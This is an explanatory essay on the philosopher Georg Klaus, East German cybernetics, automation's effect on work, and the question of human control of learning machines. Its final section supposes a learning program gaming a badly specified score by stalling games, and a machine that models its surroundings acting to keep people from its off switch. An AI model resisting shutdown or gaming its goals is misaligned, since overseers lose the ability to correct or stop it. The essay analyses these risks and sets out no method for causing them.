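# Georg Klaus on Automation, Work and Human Control of Machines under Socialism

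## Who was Georg Klaus, and what did he mean by cybernetics and automation?

Georg Klaus (1912–1974) was an East German philosopher and logician who did more than anyone else to make cybernetics respectable in his country. Cybernetics is the general science of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book, after wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Klaus took it up in the 1950s, when defenders of dialectical materialism, the official Marxist philosophy of the Soviet bloc, still condemned it. By the mid-1960s the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) had adopted much of the vocabulary of cybernetics. Klaus also wrote about how automatic machines would change work, whether people would stay in charge of them, and why he expected socialism to suit such machines better than capitalism did.

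### A logician's career

Klaus, a railway worker's son from Nuremberg, began a mathematics degree at Erlangen in 1932. The Nazis arrested him in 1933 as a communist organiser and held him for about five years, partly in the Dachau concentration camp. In *Red Helmsman*, the historian Baker (2011) suspects that without this record Klaus could hardly have promoted cybernetics as successfully as he did. After the war he moved to the Soviet zone and took a doctorate at Jena in 1948. His thesis dealt with isomorphism, the relation between things that differ in material but share a structure. This is close to what Baker describes as the central idea of cybernetics, that purposeful systems with similar organisation behave in similar ways, whether they are social, biological or mechanical.

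In 1953 Klaus took the chair of logic and epistemology (the theory of knowledge) at the Humboldt University in Berlin. Baker says he was also rector of the university, but Klaus's former student Franz (2013), in *»Die marxistischen Klassiker sind keine Kirchenväter«*, says he directed the philosophy institute, which is more likely to be right. The essay's title quotes a remark Klaus made in 1964, that the Marxist classics are not Church Fathers. He added that Marx and his successors had said nothing about mathematical logic, quantum physics or cybernetics, so Marxist philosophers would have to do the thinking themselves instead of looking for quotations.

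Klaus read English and French but knew no Russian, which was unusual for an East German professor of his rank. Another student, Thiel, remembers him holding up Wiener's book in front of a class in 1951 (*Rainer Thiel und die Kybernetik*, 2020). Thiel had earlier been more cautious, according to *Kybernetik in der DDR* by the historian Segal (2001). In conversations with Segal, he supposed only that Klaus might have got hold of the book by 1952.

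After students at the institute wrote a reform pamphlet in 1957, the party broke up the teaching staff and moved Klaus to the Academy of Sciences. He led its philosophy group from 1959 and its commission for cybernetics from February 1961. He was seriously ill from about 1962 and wrote most of his well-known books while ill.

The first of the main books, *Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* (Cybernetics from a Philosophical Viewpoint, 1961), argues that cybernetics agrees with dialectical materialism and even confirms it. It had reached a fourth edition by 1965. *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* (Cybernetics and Society, 1964) applies cybernetics to social life. Franz reads its revised edition of 1972 as a desperate defence of the economic reforms of the previous decade. *Kybernetik und Erkenntnistheorie* (Cybernetics and Epistemology, 1966) applies cybernetics to the theory of knowledge. Also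 in 1966, Klaus and his student Heinz Liebscher published a popular introduction, *Was ist, was soll Kybernetik?* (What Is Cybernetics, and What Is It For?), which went through nine editions and 100,000 copies. *Spieltheorie in philosophischer Sicht* (Game Theory from a Philosophical Viewpoint, 1968) treats the mathematics of strategic games as a subject for philosophers. Dogmatic colleagues attacked Klaus for citing "class enemies" such as John von Neumann in it. *Kybernetik – eine neue Universalphilosophie der Gesellschaft?* (Cybernetics: A New Universal Philosophy of Society?, 1973) came out in a series devoted to criticising bourgeois ideology, after the party had turned against cybernetics.

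### Feedback, steering and regulation

The standard example of a cybernetic system is the thermostat. Suppose somebody sets one to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a controller subtracts the reading from the set value. While the two match, the heater stays off. Then somebody opens a window, which engineers would call a disturbance, and the room cools to 18 degrees. The difference is now 2 degrees, and any positive difference switches the heater on. As the room warms, the sensor sends new readings to the controller, which switches the heater off again at 20 degrees.

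Feedback is the return of information about a system's results to the part that controls it. In a thermostat, this information is the temperature readings sent from the room to the controller. The feedback is negative because the correction works against the deviation. Positive feedback makes a deviation grow, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a screech.

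If a clock replaces the thermostat's sensor and runs the heater from six to seven every morning, the room may well reach 20 degrees on an ordinary day. With the window open, the room stays cold, but the clock runs exactly as before. In German, the clock's kind of control is called *Steuerung* (steering), which means control by commands that no feedback corrects. The thermostat's kind is called *Regelung* (regulation), which uses feedback to correct departures from a set goal. English tends to use "control" for both, which blurs a distinction that Klaus relied on heavily.

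A feedback loop does not need electronics. Thiel says that he understood negative feedback at the age of ten from a toilet cistern, in which a float on a lever shuts off the water when the tank is full. He adds that cybernetics is concerned with the structure of the loop, whatever it is made of. Klaus could therefore apply the same terms to heating systems, firms and governments. In 1966, in a passage that Franz quotes, he wrote that complete democracy would consist entirely of regulation, while total centralism would correspond to perfect steering. He left aside what such a steered system would mean for freedom and human dignity and asked whether it could function at all, a pointed question in a one-party state with a central plan.

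He could take the comparison very literally. In a 1965 article on socialist management, which Segal reports, he and Gerda Schnauß applied a theorem from communication engineering to the work of a director in charge of a group of state-owned firms. The theorem, from the American engineer Claude Shannon, gives the longest interval at which one can measure a fluctuating signal without losing track of it. If the fastest fluctuation has the frequency *B*, the interval must be shorter than 1/(2*B*). Output that rises and falls over eight weeks has a frequency of 1/8 per week, so the director would need figures more often than every four weeks. Klaus and Schnauß argued that ignoring the rule leads to either a loss of quality or superfluous paperwork. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes accurate measurements, and a factory's reports to its superiors are less reliable than instrument readings.

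According to Segal, Klaus divided cybernetics into four parts: regulation, systems, information and game theory. Thiel remembers algorithms instead of systems.

### What automation adds to mechanization

Mechanization takes over a worker's physical effort, and automation also takes over the control of the process. A mechanical stoker that shovels coal into a boiler is an example of mechanization, because somebody still has to watch the pressure gauge and change the supply of coal. The process becomes automated when a controller connects the gauge to the stoker, so that the stoker supplies more coal when the pressure falls and less when it rises. Automation also includes the processing of information, as when a computer carries out a long calculation without a clerk directing each step.

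The contrast is common in engineering, and this wording of it is not Klaus's. The closest version from his circle is in Thiel's thesis on the cybernetic side of Marx's *Capital*, which Segal (2009) cites in *Programmer un pays*. Thiel pointed out that Marx had already separated the energy that operates a process from the energy that controls it, and he quoted a passage in which Marx describes people increasingly acting as controllers or regulators of production. The passage is impressive as a forerunner of cybernetics, but it fits the boiler house with the mechanical stoker better than the one with the automatic controller, because the automatic controller replaces the person who regulates the machine.

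East German writers used the term "scientific-technical revolution" for the wider change that automation, computing and science-based production were bringing about. Klaus was using the term by 1958, and it was politically valuable to him because cybernetics already had a very bad reputation when it arrived in East Germany.

### From pseudo-science to party programme

The earliest mention of cybernetics that Segal found in East Germany is a translated Soviet article of 1952, which presented it as a new "science" of obscurantists. He sorts the objections of the time into three groups. First, cybernetics was American, and the automation that went with it recalled Taylorism, the American practice of timing and subdividing every movement of a worker, whereas Soviet automation was supposed to free workers for creative tasks. Second, its philosophy looked wrong. Third, it threatened established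 doctrine in particular sciences. In economics, a theory of self-regulating systems might justify the market, and in biology, feedback had no place in Ivan Pavlov's theory of reflexes.

The charge that cybernetics was "bourgeois" followed from the Marxist view that a society's economic base shapes its science. On this view, a theory from capitalist America, developed at conferences paid for by an heiress's foundation, would carry capitalist ideology. Klaus did not dispute that a society shapes its science, but Baker shows that in *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* he drew the opposite conclusion, that socialists needed a cybernetics of their own.

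The charge of idealism, the doctrine that ideas come before matter, had more substance. Wiener had written that "information is information, not matter or energy", and that no materialism which denied this could survive. To a dialectical materialist, who held that the world consists of matter alone, this sounded like a third kind of stuff. Critics quoted Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* of 1908, in which he warned about mathematicians who lose sight of matter until only equations remain. Klaus's eventual answer, which Baker takes from a 1972 dictionary of philosophy, was that information is a property of properties, rather than an object or a property of an object. It therefore depends on material things without being one. Klaus conceded to Wiener that information cannot be reduced to matter or energy, but maintained, as a materialist, that it cannot exist without matter. This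 was more than a change of wording, though an engineer could have worked equally well with either view.

It is unclear how much the campaign hindered research. Segal notes that it ran mainly in philosophy and humanities journals, that *Pravda* did not take part, and that Soviet scientists could work on the same problems if they did not use the word "cybernetics". When Shannon's papers were published in Russian in 1953, the translators avoided the words "information", "entropy" and even "mathematical".

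Stalin died in 1953, and in 1954 the Soviet party leadership began to criticise dogmatism in the sciences. On 19 November 1954 the mathematician Arnošt Kolman gave a lecture entitled "What is Cybernetics?" at the Soviet party's Academy of Social Sciences. Much of it was a sober introduction to the subject. Kolman also argued, in a tone close to ridicule, that capitalists would surely not found institutes, hold congresses and spend enormous sums merely to discredit Pavlov, when they had much cheaper ways of making propaganda. He supported this argument with passages from Marx, Engels, Lenin and Stalin. Baker says that Kolman was transferred to Prague as a penalty for the lecture. The lecture also gave East Germans a Soviet text to cite, and Klaus, although he knew no Russian, got it into the East German magazine *Forum* in 1955.

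Klaus followed it with a 1957 lecture on electronic and human brains and, in July 1958, a fifteen-page article in *Einheit*, the theoretical journal of the SED's Central Committee. Segal calls the article a real strategy for winning over the comrades, and the order of its argument supports this reading. Klaus wrote seven pages on Marx and the situation of the Soviet Union before he introduced the word "cybernetics", together with the question of whether machines can think. He told his readers that the Americans could not have built the atomic bomb without the computer ENIAC, and that without computers there would have been no Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched the year before. He compared the speeds of three computers: ENIAC could do 250 multiplications a second, BESK in Stockholm 3,000, and BESM in Moscow 8,000. He called such computers a special mark of the scientific-technical revolution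 then getting under way in the East.

He turned to the theory only after this. He explained that information theory makes the content of a message measurable, and reproduced Shannon's diagram of communication without the noise. He also remarked on a surprising analogy with thermodynamics, in which information has the form of negative entropy, or disorder with the sign reversed. He concluded that the analogy between human beings, animals and machines leads to the concept of cybernetics.

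The article was clever persuasion, but parts of its argument are unsound. ENIAC did its first work in December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, so it could not have helped build the first atomic bombs. The table of speeds compares an American machine of 1945 with newer European ones, so it is weak evidence of who was ahead in 1958. Still, it tied cybernetics to things the party already wanted, and Segal thinks the subject could count as officially recognised after the article appeared.

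Resistance continued. The physicist Robert Rompe and the biologist Rapoport spoke against cybernetics in the Academy, and the philosopher Hermann Ley remained an implacable opponent of Klaus. In April 1961 Klaus and *Einheit* held a consultation on cybernetics, philosophy and society with more than thirty scholars from different fields. Thiel, who drew up the list, recalls that the journal also wanted people from outside the party. Klaus put forward twelve theses. According to Segal, he devoted the sixth entirely to *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*, the book critics had been quoting, and used Lenin's remark that modern physics was about to give birth to dialectical materialism. In his report, a supplement to the July issue, Thiel blamed dogmatic social scientists and journal editors for the country's backwardness in cybernetics.

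*Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* followed in August. By then critics had difficulty getting into print. The main philosophy journal did not publish a review in which Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, who also opposed the dogmatists, accused Georg Klaus of being dogmatic himself. Segal attributes the omission to Klaus's personal standing. The published record therefore makes agreement look wider than it was.

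Most of the others accepted cybernetics after the Soviet leadership endorsed it. At the Soviet party congress of 1961, Nikita Khrushchev called for the wide use of cybernetics in industry, planning and administration, and the SED's Central Committee took up his call a month later. When the Academy set up a cybernetics section in 1962, Klaus asked the mathematician Kurt Schröder to chair it because he knew that a famous mathematician would meet less hostility. More than 600 people attended one of that year's conferences. Klaus edited the proceedings of another, *Kybernetik in Wissenschaft, Technik und Wirtschaft der DDR*, which appeared just as the SED met for its sixth congress in January 1963. At the congress, the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, declared that cybernetics was to receive special support. Klaus then wrote an article on what philosophers had to do in response.

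## How did Klaus expect automation to change work?

### Schematic and creative thinking

Klaus distinguished schematic thinking, which follows an algorithm with every step fixed beforehand, from creative thinking, which proceeds by trial and error. Franz explains that Klaus meant two ways of doing a task as well as two ways of looking at it, which gives the distinction a practical use. A computer needs instructions rather than a theory, so a machine can take over a task if somebody can write it out as a complete set of instructions. According to *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* (2015), the new "electronic brain" of the 1950s seemed to threaten reason, the one faculty that had set people above machines. Under Klaus's distinction, it threatened only schematic thinking.

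Klaus drew the contrast for thinking in general, but a factory job can be divided in the same way. Suppose a turner is making steel shafts on a lathe, and the drawing specifies a diameter of 40.00 millimetres. The turner measures a shaft and finds that it is 40.06 millimetres across. Because the tool cuts all the way round the shaft, moving the tool inwards by 0.03 millimetres reduces the diameter by 0.06 millimetres. The turner moves the tool, cuts again and measures again. These steps are the same every time, so a gauge and a controller could carry them out.

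Then a batch comes off the lathe with ripples in the surface, and no table gives the cause. The turner tries a lower speed, which makes the ripples worse, and a tighter clamp, which makes no difference. Along the way, the turner notices that the ripples appear only on bars from one delivery of steel and that a sharper tool cures them. Klaus described trial and error similarly in a passage on how people invent new games with signs. He wrote that the method does not run in a straight line and that it produces indifferent, unwanted and unexpected results along with the ones people want.

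The line between the two kinds of task moves, however. Once the turner knows that this steel needs a sharper tool, the rule can go into the table, and a machine can follow it next time. Successful creative work thus becomes schematic work, so people keep their share only as long as new problems arise. Klaus also did not reserve trial and error for people. He looked forward to machines that would "play" with symbols faster and on a larger scale than any human nervous system could. The distinction is therefore more useful for classifying tasks at a given time than for identifying work that will always need a person.

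Klaus's most direct forecast about jobs is in *Zukunftsperspektiven* (Prospects for the Future), an unfinished essay published long after his death. In *Techno-utópia és science fiction az NDK-ban*, the Hungarian scholar Kiss thinks Klaus probably wrote it in the early 1970s. Much of it concerns office and intellectual work. Klaus expected computers to overtake the human brain in many fields soon. Automatic readers would transfer whole libraries to electronic storage, translating machines would save people the trouble of learning languages, and video conferences would replace most business travel.

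In Kiss's summary, Klaus also expected a class of technicians and engineers to replace the working class almost completely. But in the German sentence that Kiss quotes in a note, Klaus writes only of a considerable regrouping within the working class. The subject was politically sensitive in a state whose ruling party claimed to represent the workers. If technicians still counted as workers, automation would change workers' jobs without abolishing the working class.

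### The knower, the maker and the player

Franz finds that Klaus's contrast between schematic and creative thinking rests on a picture of human beings that Klaus never set out in one place. In this picture, *Homo sapiens*, the knower, is the theorist who wants to understand the world. *Homo faber*, the maker, invents and operates technical devices. Klaus put *Homo ludens*, the player, between them. The player tries things out, makes up new rules and sees what happens. Klaus treated the player as an indispensable link in a feedback loop that joins all three to their surroundings.

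A turner acts as a maker when cutting a shaft, as a knower when applying an understanding of how steel behaves under a tool, and as a player when changing the speed to see what happens. If a machine takes over the cutting and measuring, most of the maker's routine work disappears, and the knower's calculations may be automated too. The player's role shrinks least, because nobody can write instructions for an experiment whose purpose is still unclear. Play would therefore become a larger part of work itself, not only of free time. Klaus even saw the cooperation of people and computers, which he called man-machine symbiosis, as a kind of joint play.

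This idea is attractive, but it suits a research institute better than a machine shop. Play produces unwanted results as well as wanted ones, and somebody has to bear the losses. A turner who spoils ten shafts while looking for the cause of a ripple has ten fewer to count towards the month's plan. Franz adds a fourth figure, *Homo patiens*, the human being who suffers, whom he finds implied throughout Klaus's work. A theory of industrial work would need that figure too, because somebody has to put up with whatever dull tasks the machines leave.

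### The watchman beside the machine

The Marxist source for the hope that automation would improve work is a passage in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx wrote in 1857 and 1858. Marx describes a stage of industry at which workers act on the material through a natural process that they have turned into an industrial one, rather than through a tool. The worker steps to the side of production and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Wealth then depends less on the hours people work than on their understanding of nature and their ability to control it collectively.

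The passage became a standard text of East German doctrine. The entry *Automatisierung* in a 1982 East German philosophical dictionary quotes it at length. According to the entry, the worker in automated production supervises the process and masters it scientifically, and people keep the tasks of planning, directing and checking. It adds that automation under socialism must always serve the creative abilities of working people. Mark Mitin, a Soviet philosopher, had expressed similar views in a 1963 interview with an East German engineering magazine. The interview included the statement that the "cleverer" a machine is, the more chances people have to develop their creative inclinations. None of this wording can be traced to Klaus, although his student Thiel also drew on Marx's remarks about people as regulators of production.

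The doctrine holds that automation frees workers from manual work and that their new work is creative. The second claim does not obviously follow from the first, because Marx's watchman no longer does manual work, but watching is not in itself creative. Marx could assume that the watchman would also understand the process, because he was describing a society that had developed everybody's knowledge. A factory that installs an automatic line has to run it with the workers it already has, whether or not they understand the process.

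Soviet-bloc critics had drawn a comparison with Taylorism in the early 1950s because of the same gap. Like Taylor's time studies, automation starts by breaking a job, such as a turner's, into measured steps, which a controller can then perform. A half-automated factory may leave people with the few simple motions that the machines cannot yet make. The critics had a point, though Lenin had urged Soviet Russia in 1918 to study and try out Taylor's methods.

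Communist writers replied that socialist automation would free workers for creative tasks. They reasoned that the social content of automation depends on who owns the means of production. This argument appears in the dictionary entry and is again general doctrine, not specific to Klaus. It is plausible for wages or dismissals but much weaker for the job itself, because a worker who feeds a press every four seconds makes the same motion whoever owns the press.

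### The argument about jobs

East German writers treated unemployment as the best proof that socialism could handle automation and capitalism could not. Schwarz (2015), in *Zauberschlüssel zu einem Zukunftsparadies der Menschheit*, a dissertation on the automation debates in the two German states, shows how they used Western pessimism to argue this. They cited Wiener's warning that automatic machines would cause far worse unemployment than in the 1930s, and an estimate by the American magazine *Automatic Control* of a hundred dismissals for every job under "maximum automation". The SED Central Committee's commission for technical progress held that automation did social harm only under capitalism.

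Klaus agreed with this line and had already argued in 1964 that private ownership prevented the full use of cybernetics. In *Zukunftsperspektiven* he predicted that capitalist countries would not know what to do with their redundant workers. At best, the jobless would form an army of lackeys and parasites who lived by waiting on the upper bourgeoisie. He thought socialist countries could easily deal with the tensions by extending education and gradually increasing free time.

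The East German author Michael Miller had replied to the West German Social Democrats, who discussed automation at their Munich congress in 1956. He welcomed their concern about mass unemployment, but held that state planning in a capitalist country would only serve the monopolies, whose representatives did the planning, and that only abolishing private ownership would help. East German readers could look to Soviet figures for evidence that the socialist alternative worked. The Soviet working day had fallen from 9.9 to 6.93 hours, services were creating new jobs, and the Soviet Union expected a shortage of labour. Schwarz notes, however, that the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported in 1967 that unemployed people in the Soviet Union ended up back in agriculture.

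Günter Friedrichs, head of the automation department at the West German metalworkers' union IG Metall, provided better evidence in the same year. He had no wish to play down the dangers. In *Der arbeitende Mensch im Zugriff der Kybernetik*, he calculated that West German industry needed 203 hours of labour to make goods worth 1,000 marks in 1950, but only 78 hours to make the same quantity in 1966. He attributed this fall of 62 per cent, or nearly 6 per cent a year, to automation and other modern technology.

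The saving in labour had not caused mass unemployment, because output had grown and working hours had fallen. According to Klaus's figures, industrial output rose by 25.4 per cent from 1961 to 1966, while working time per employee fell by 5.7 per cent and the number of employees hardly changed. Output per hour must therefore have risen by about a third (1.254 divided by 0.943 is 1.33). If output and hours had both stayed at their 1961 level, industry would have needed only three-quarters of its workforce.

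Growth stopped in the second half of 1966. Friedrichs estimated that by May 1967 the volume of employment had shrunk in a year by the equivalent of well over a million people, counting short-time work and foreign workers who had gone home. Two years earlier, the president of the employers' federation had said that the predicted mass unemployment had not come and would not come. Friedrichs blamed the government and the central bank for the slump itself, but he argued that automation goes on saving labour in a slump, when no new production employs the people it displaces.

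These figures do not fit the SED position very well. They confirm that workers in a capitalist country could lose their jobs to machines, but also show that private industry cut its need for labour by more than half without mass unemployment. Friedrichs's condition is mostly arithmetic. If output per hour rises, then total output must rise, hours must fall, or some people must lose their work, and a planned economy faces the same choice. Klaus's remedies were close to those of the West German unions, since more education and more leisure both reduce the hours people spend at work. He differed in his confidence that a socialist state would apply them as a matter of course. East Germany avoided open unemployment, but it was short of labour throughout its existence, so automation never really tested the promise.

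### Retraining and the button-pressers

Friedrichs was more troubled by what happened to people who kept a job. He thought young people might benefit from the new technology if they trained for the right occupations, but those already at work were more likely to move down than up. In one operation of the most modern West German car factory, he counted 142 wage cuts in the first eight months of 1966, of between 20 pfennigs and 1.48 marks an hour, even though the plant guaranteed transferred workers their old wage for three months. He wanted contracts securing early notice, retraining, about six months' pay for those dismissed and a wage guarantee for those moved to worse jobs.

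Klaus's proposal to lengthen education mainly helps the young. It does little for a fifty-year-old lathe operator whose skill has lost its value, and a state that owns every factory still has to decide what that person will do instead.

Friedrichs also described the watchman's job. Where automation had gaps, people stood at the joints between automatic systems, fixed their attention on one point and had to be ready to make corrections at any moment. He called the mental strain extreme. In more complete installations, the machine switched itself off when something went wrong, and a light on a panel showed the supervisor where. Repairing the fault was usually somebody else's job. Some managers wanted skilled people who knew the machine, while others preferred workers from outside the trade because they wanted people who would not try to understand it and would just press a button when a light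 came on. Automation was also creating new routine work, such as punching cards for computers.

The panel operator's job is the strongest evidence in this debate against the idea that automation leaves people with creative work. The machine does the schematic task of running the process and the repair crew does the trial and error, so the operator does neither. Socialist ownership might have stopped managers from deliberately choosing ignorant workers, but it could not have removed the strain caused by gaps in the machinery.

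### What happened in East Germany

East German theorists expected automation to spread from single machines to whole factories, then to branches of industry and finally to the entire economy. The philosopher Kurt Teßmann argued in 1962 that a process is worth automating fully only if the product stays the same for a long time. A planned economy could keep the product unchanged, while a capitalist firm had to follow the market. Schwarz does not find this foolish for its time, and notes that Herwart Opitz, writing in West Germany, also thought the Soviet Union's small range of products gave it an advantage.

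Machine tools then developed in another direction. Numerically controlled tools take their movements from a program, and the later CNC tools have their own computer. A factory can make a different shaft by changing the program and keeping the machine. Automation became profitable for small firms and short production runs, and the advantage that Teßmann had expected from planning disappeared. Schwarz credits East German toolmakers with catching up in the earlier technology but judges their efforts in CNC inadequate. East German writers remained optimistic until the end of the state, for reasons that had long been out of date.

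Schwarz (2015) observes in *Werkzeuge der Geschichte* that West German engineers and social scientists also took it for granted that automated factories would improve working conditions. East German philosophers and engineers went further and expected an end to alienated labour, in which workers have no control over what they make or how they make it. They had tied the promise of better work to the superiority of socialism, so when the promise failed, it became a burden for the state in a way that it did not in the West.

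Even people whose jobs were clearly creative struggled to find time for creative work. In 1963 Horst Peschel, the president of the East German engineers' association, complained to the SED congress that engineers were losing time to tasks outside their profession, and asked the party to relieve them of all administrative work. The university reform that began in 1967 aimed to focus research on outstanding results for industry. But staff at the technical college in Karl-Marx-Stadt, which the state was building up as a centre for automated manufacturing, soon complained that the reform had created so much new bureaucracy that many professors had less time for research than before.

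## Why did Klaus think people would stay in control of self-regulating machines?

Automation hands control of a process to a machine. Klaus was confident that people would still control the machine, even though he expected machines to learn from experience and form a picture of the world around them. He described this with a concept he also applied to the human brain.

### Machines with an internal model

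Franz recounts that Klaus took the concept of the internal model from the West German engineer Karl Steinbuch, who wrote *Automat und Mensch* (Automaton and Man). An internal model is a system's stored picture of its surroundings. By Steinbuch's definition, the system tests several possible actions on this model, works out how the outside world would probably react to each, and carries out only the one that brings the desired reaction. It learns by using its successes and failures to improve the model.

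Klaus had relied on an internal model himself when he played blindfold chess as a political prisoner. He later remarked that no warder could take away the board in his head. He thought the highest way for a cybernetic system to deal with its surroundings was to build a model of them. He believed that organisms in general have such models, and he expected "thinking machines" to have them too.

In the 1973 edition of *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft*, Klaus described how these machines would develop. At first the designer supplies the internal model, and the machine cannot change it. He compared this with apriorism, the doctrine that people have some knowledge before any experience. A more advanced machine changes its model according to what succeeds and fails. It can experiment on the model only at this stage.

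A chess program with a fixed model might count a pawn as 1 point, a bishop as 3 and a rook as 5. It gives up a bishop and a pawn to win a rook because the exchange gains 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 point. But the pawn was sheltering its king, and the opponent gives checkmate fifteen moves later, much further ahead than the program can calculate. If the same position comes up again, the program makes the same exchange and loses again.

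A learning program may start with the same values, but it adjusts them after each game. After a run of such defeats, it subtracts 2 points for an exposed king. The exchange now comes to 1 − 2 = −1, and the program declines it. Like the fixed program, it tries out moves on its model, but it also tries out changes to the model and keeps those that win games. Such machines already existed when Klaus was writing. In 1959 the American engineer Arthur Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who had programmed it.

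Klaus also hoped that machines that "play" with symbols would give people much more freedom to invent new systems of signs. A computer works only with what he called the operative sense of a sign, the rules for using it, and not with its eidetic sense, which is its content. He did not regard this as much of a handicap, because the players in Hermann Hesse's *The Glass Bead Game*, a novel he loved, do the same. As he described the game, they give their signs a content at the start and then work with the rules alone. He was convinced that thinking becomes more productive when material symbols replace thoughts.

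### Electronic brain and human brain

Klaus discussed the rivalry between people and computers in a 1957 lecture, *Electronic Brain against Human Brain?*, to the Society for the Dissemination of Scientific Knowledge. According to Segal (2021), in *The Introduction of Cybernetics in the GDR*, he presented cybernetics as a theory of the new calculating machines and, like Kolman, compared its importance with that of atomic energy. His student Liebscher recalled that Klaus opposed both those who vulgarised cybernetics by treating everything as mechanism and those who rejected it in the name of a sham dialectical materialism.

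According to Kiss, the lecture set off fierce arguments in East Germany, and Klaus largely repeated it in *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft*. There it became a chapter on the sociology of man-machine symbiosis, which treats humans and machines as partners, each doing what it does best, rather than as the rivals of the lecture's title.

Klaus thought that the two partners, human and machine, differed in kind. In a passage that Baranowsky quotes in *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)*, a West German article of the early 1960s, Klaus calls thinking a function of the highest form of motion of matter. The idea comes from Friedrich Engels, who held that physical, chemical and living processes each have laws of their own, which the laws of the level below do not fully explain. Klaus concluded that a model at a lower level can never reproduce the essence of thinking, only analogous structures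 and certain features. In his view, no system of words and definitions can remove the qualitative difference between a computer and a brain.

Klaus still defended expressions such as "machine memory" and the "foresight" of a machine as instructive provocations with a rational meaning. He only wanted philosophers to correct the loose usage, because idealists and theologians kept basing speculations on it.

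This account of thinking may be reasonable, but it does not show that people will stay in control. A chess program can beat a person even if it lacks the essence of thought. Cybernetics makes the problem worse, because its central idea is that systems with similar organisation behave in similar ways. A machine that reproduces the structure of a person's planning will therefore produce similar plans, even without that essence.

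A narrower claim, that machines cannot think dialectically, appeared in "Control Loops and Organisms", an article in the party newspaper *Neues Deutschland* on 15 October 1960. According to Segal, one paragraph presented cybernetics as a confirmation of dialectical materialism, and another set out to prove that robots could not grasp things through their contradictions and their development. Segal mentions the article while discussing Klaus's first book on cybernetics, but he does not name its author or give the steps of the proof, so the argument may be Klaus's or simply the general doctrine of the time. It was convenient for Marxist philosophers, who could use cybernetics without accepting that it might replace them.

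It also fits badly with what Klaus wrote in the book. He equated feedback with the dialectical relation between cause and effect, and recommended the "mathematical imitation of dialectical contradictions" as one of the methods of cybernetics. If mathematics can imitate these contradictions, a computer can presumably do the calculations. A defender could reply that dialectical thinking requires a notion of dialectics, just as a thermostat contains feedback without having any notion of it. That reply is reasonable for a thermostat, but less convincing for a machine that revises its own model when events contradict it. In any case, a machine can escape human control without thinking dialectically, as a runaway lorry does.

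### Who sets the goals?

A person sets a thermostat's temperature, and people gave the chess program the goal of winning. Klaus could therefore take it for granted that somebody outside the machine sets the goal. His reading of Hesse suggests a similar division of labour, in which people decide what the signs stand for and machines move them around. But Franz quotes no passage in which Klaus offers this as a guarantee of human control.

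The clearest statement comes from Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, whose critical review of Georg Klaus's first book on cybernetics had not been published. In *On the Categories of Possibility, Limiting Conditions and the Qualitative Development Stages*, Fuchs-Kittowski argues that a learning machine, such as a self-driving vehicle, receives its values from outside, whereas living things form theirs from within. He wants automation to combine machines' symbol processing with human creativity rather than replace people completely. This text is much later and not by Georg Klaus, although its conclusion is close to man-machine symbiosis.

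But symbiosis is not the same as control. In biology, two symbiotic species may come to depend on each other so heavily that neither can survive alone. The publisher's summary of *Mensch-Maschine-Symbiose* (2003), a posthumous selection of Klaus's essays, describes a society in which mastering technical apparatus has become people's main concern. If that is a fair description of his view, then mastery is a task that people could fail at. And if the joint play of people and machines also includes strategic games between *Homo ludens*, the human player, and a "Robo ludens", as Franz adds it might, then the machine could be an opponent.

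West German engineers also promised that people would remain the masters of machines, but they had not always said this. *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* traces the argument in the journal of their professional association. In the early 1950s, contributors described people as the weak point of production because they were slower than machines, made mistakes and got tired. One wrote in 1954 that a technical device could in principle replace a human being. The American union leader Walter Reuther said that mechanical decisions, unlike the human ones they replaced, could be made infallible. Hans Luther, a former German chancellor, suggested that dinosaurs had died out because of their tiny heads and asked whether the same might happen to people.

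Engineers were soon promising that automation would turn the worker from the machine's servant into its master. Siegfried Balke, the West German minister for atomic questions, wrote in 1957 that people's mechanical creatures would not dethrone them. That same year he remarked, rather sarcastically, that speakers on festive occasions were expected to bow to the human spirit and declare that man stood at the centre of everything. *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* treats the engineers' promise largely as a way of justifying automation to an alarmed public. If that is right, their confidence is poor evidence that anybody could control the machines.

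### The sorcerer's apprentice

Wiener was less reassuring. He expected the new industrial revolution to devalue the human brain, at least in its simpler and more routine functions, as the first had devalued the human arm. Baranowsky reports that Wiener also feared thinking machines might put humanity in the position of the sorcerer's apprentice, who in Goethe's poem enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the words that stop it and floods the house.

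The apprentice set the goal himself, and the broom did exactly what he had told it to do. So setting goals is not enough, and people also have to state them correctly and be able to withdraw them.

Stating a goal correctly is difficult even in chess. A designer might give a learning program 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for any game unfinished after 200 moves. Against stronger opponents, the program may learn to shuffle its pieces behind a wall of pawns until the game reaches the limit. Its average score then rises from −1 towards 0, so it is improving by the designer's measure, but it is not learning the good chess that the designer wanted.

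Learning also gives a machine values that nobody set. The designer of the earlier program never instructed it to deduct 2 points for an exposed king. Fuchs-Kittowski is right that the standard of success came from outside, but the program chooses between moves using the learned values, which are not in the designer's original instructions.

It is easy to withdraw a goal from a machine whose model contains only a chessboard. But Klaus was thinking of machines that model their surroundings, including the people who can switch them off. By Steinbuch's definition, such a machine tests possible actions on its model and carries out the one that brings the desired reaction. If the model can predict that the machine will achieve nothing without power, an action that keeps people away from the switch will do better in this test than one that does not. This requires no ill will and no change in the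 machine's goal. The designer can make stopping on command part of the goal, but must then state that part correctly too.

Wiener also described the problem as a dilemma, because people want their mechanical slave to be both clever and obedient, but fully achieving one means missing the other. Baranowsky, who quotes the remark, compares the thinking machine to a ship's pilot, who carries out the captain's order but has wide discretion in how to do so. Wiener's claim goes too far as a strict rule, since a program can play excellent chess and still stop when somebody presses a key. The dilemma is more serious for supervision, because a designer who wants to approve every move of a program that plays better than the designer does will have to take many of them on trust. Machines that handle symbols faster than any human nervous system, as Klaus hoped they would, are even harder to supervise,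 because nobody can follow the steps while the machine is carrying them out.

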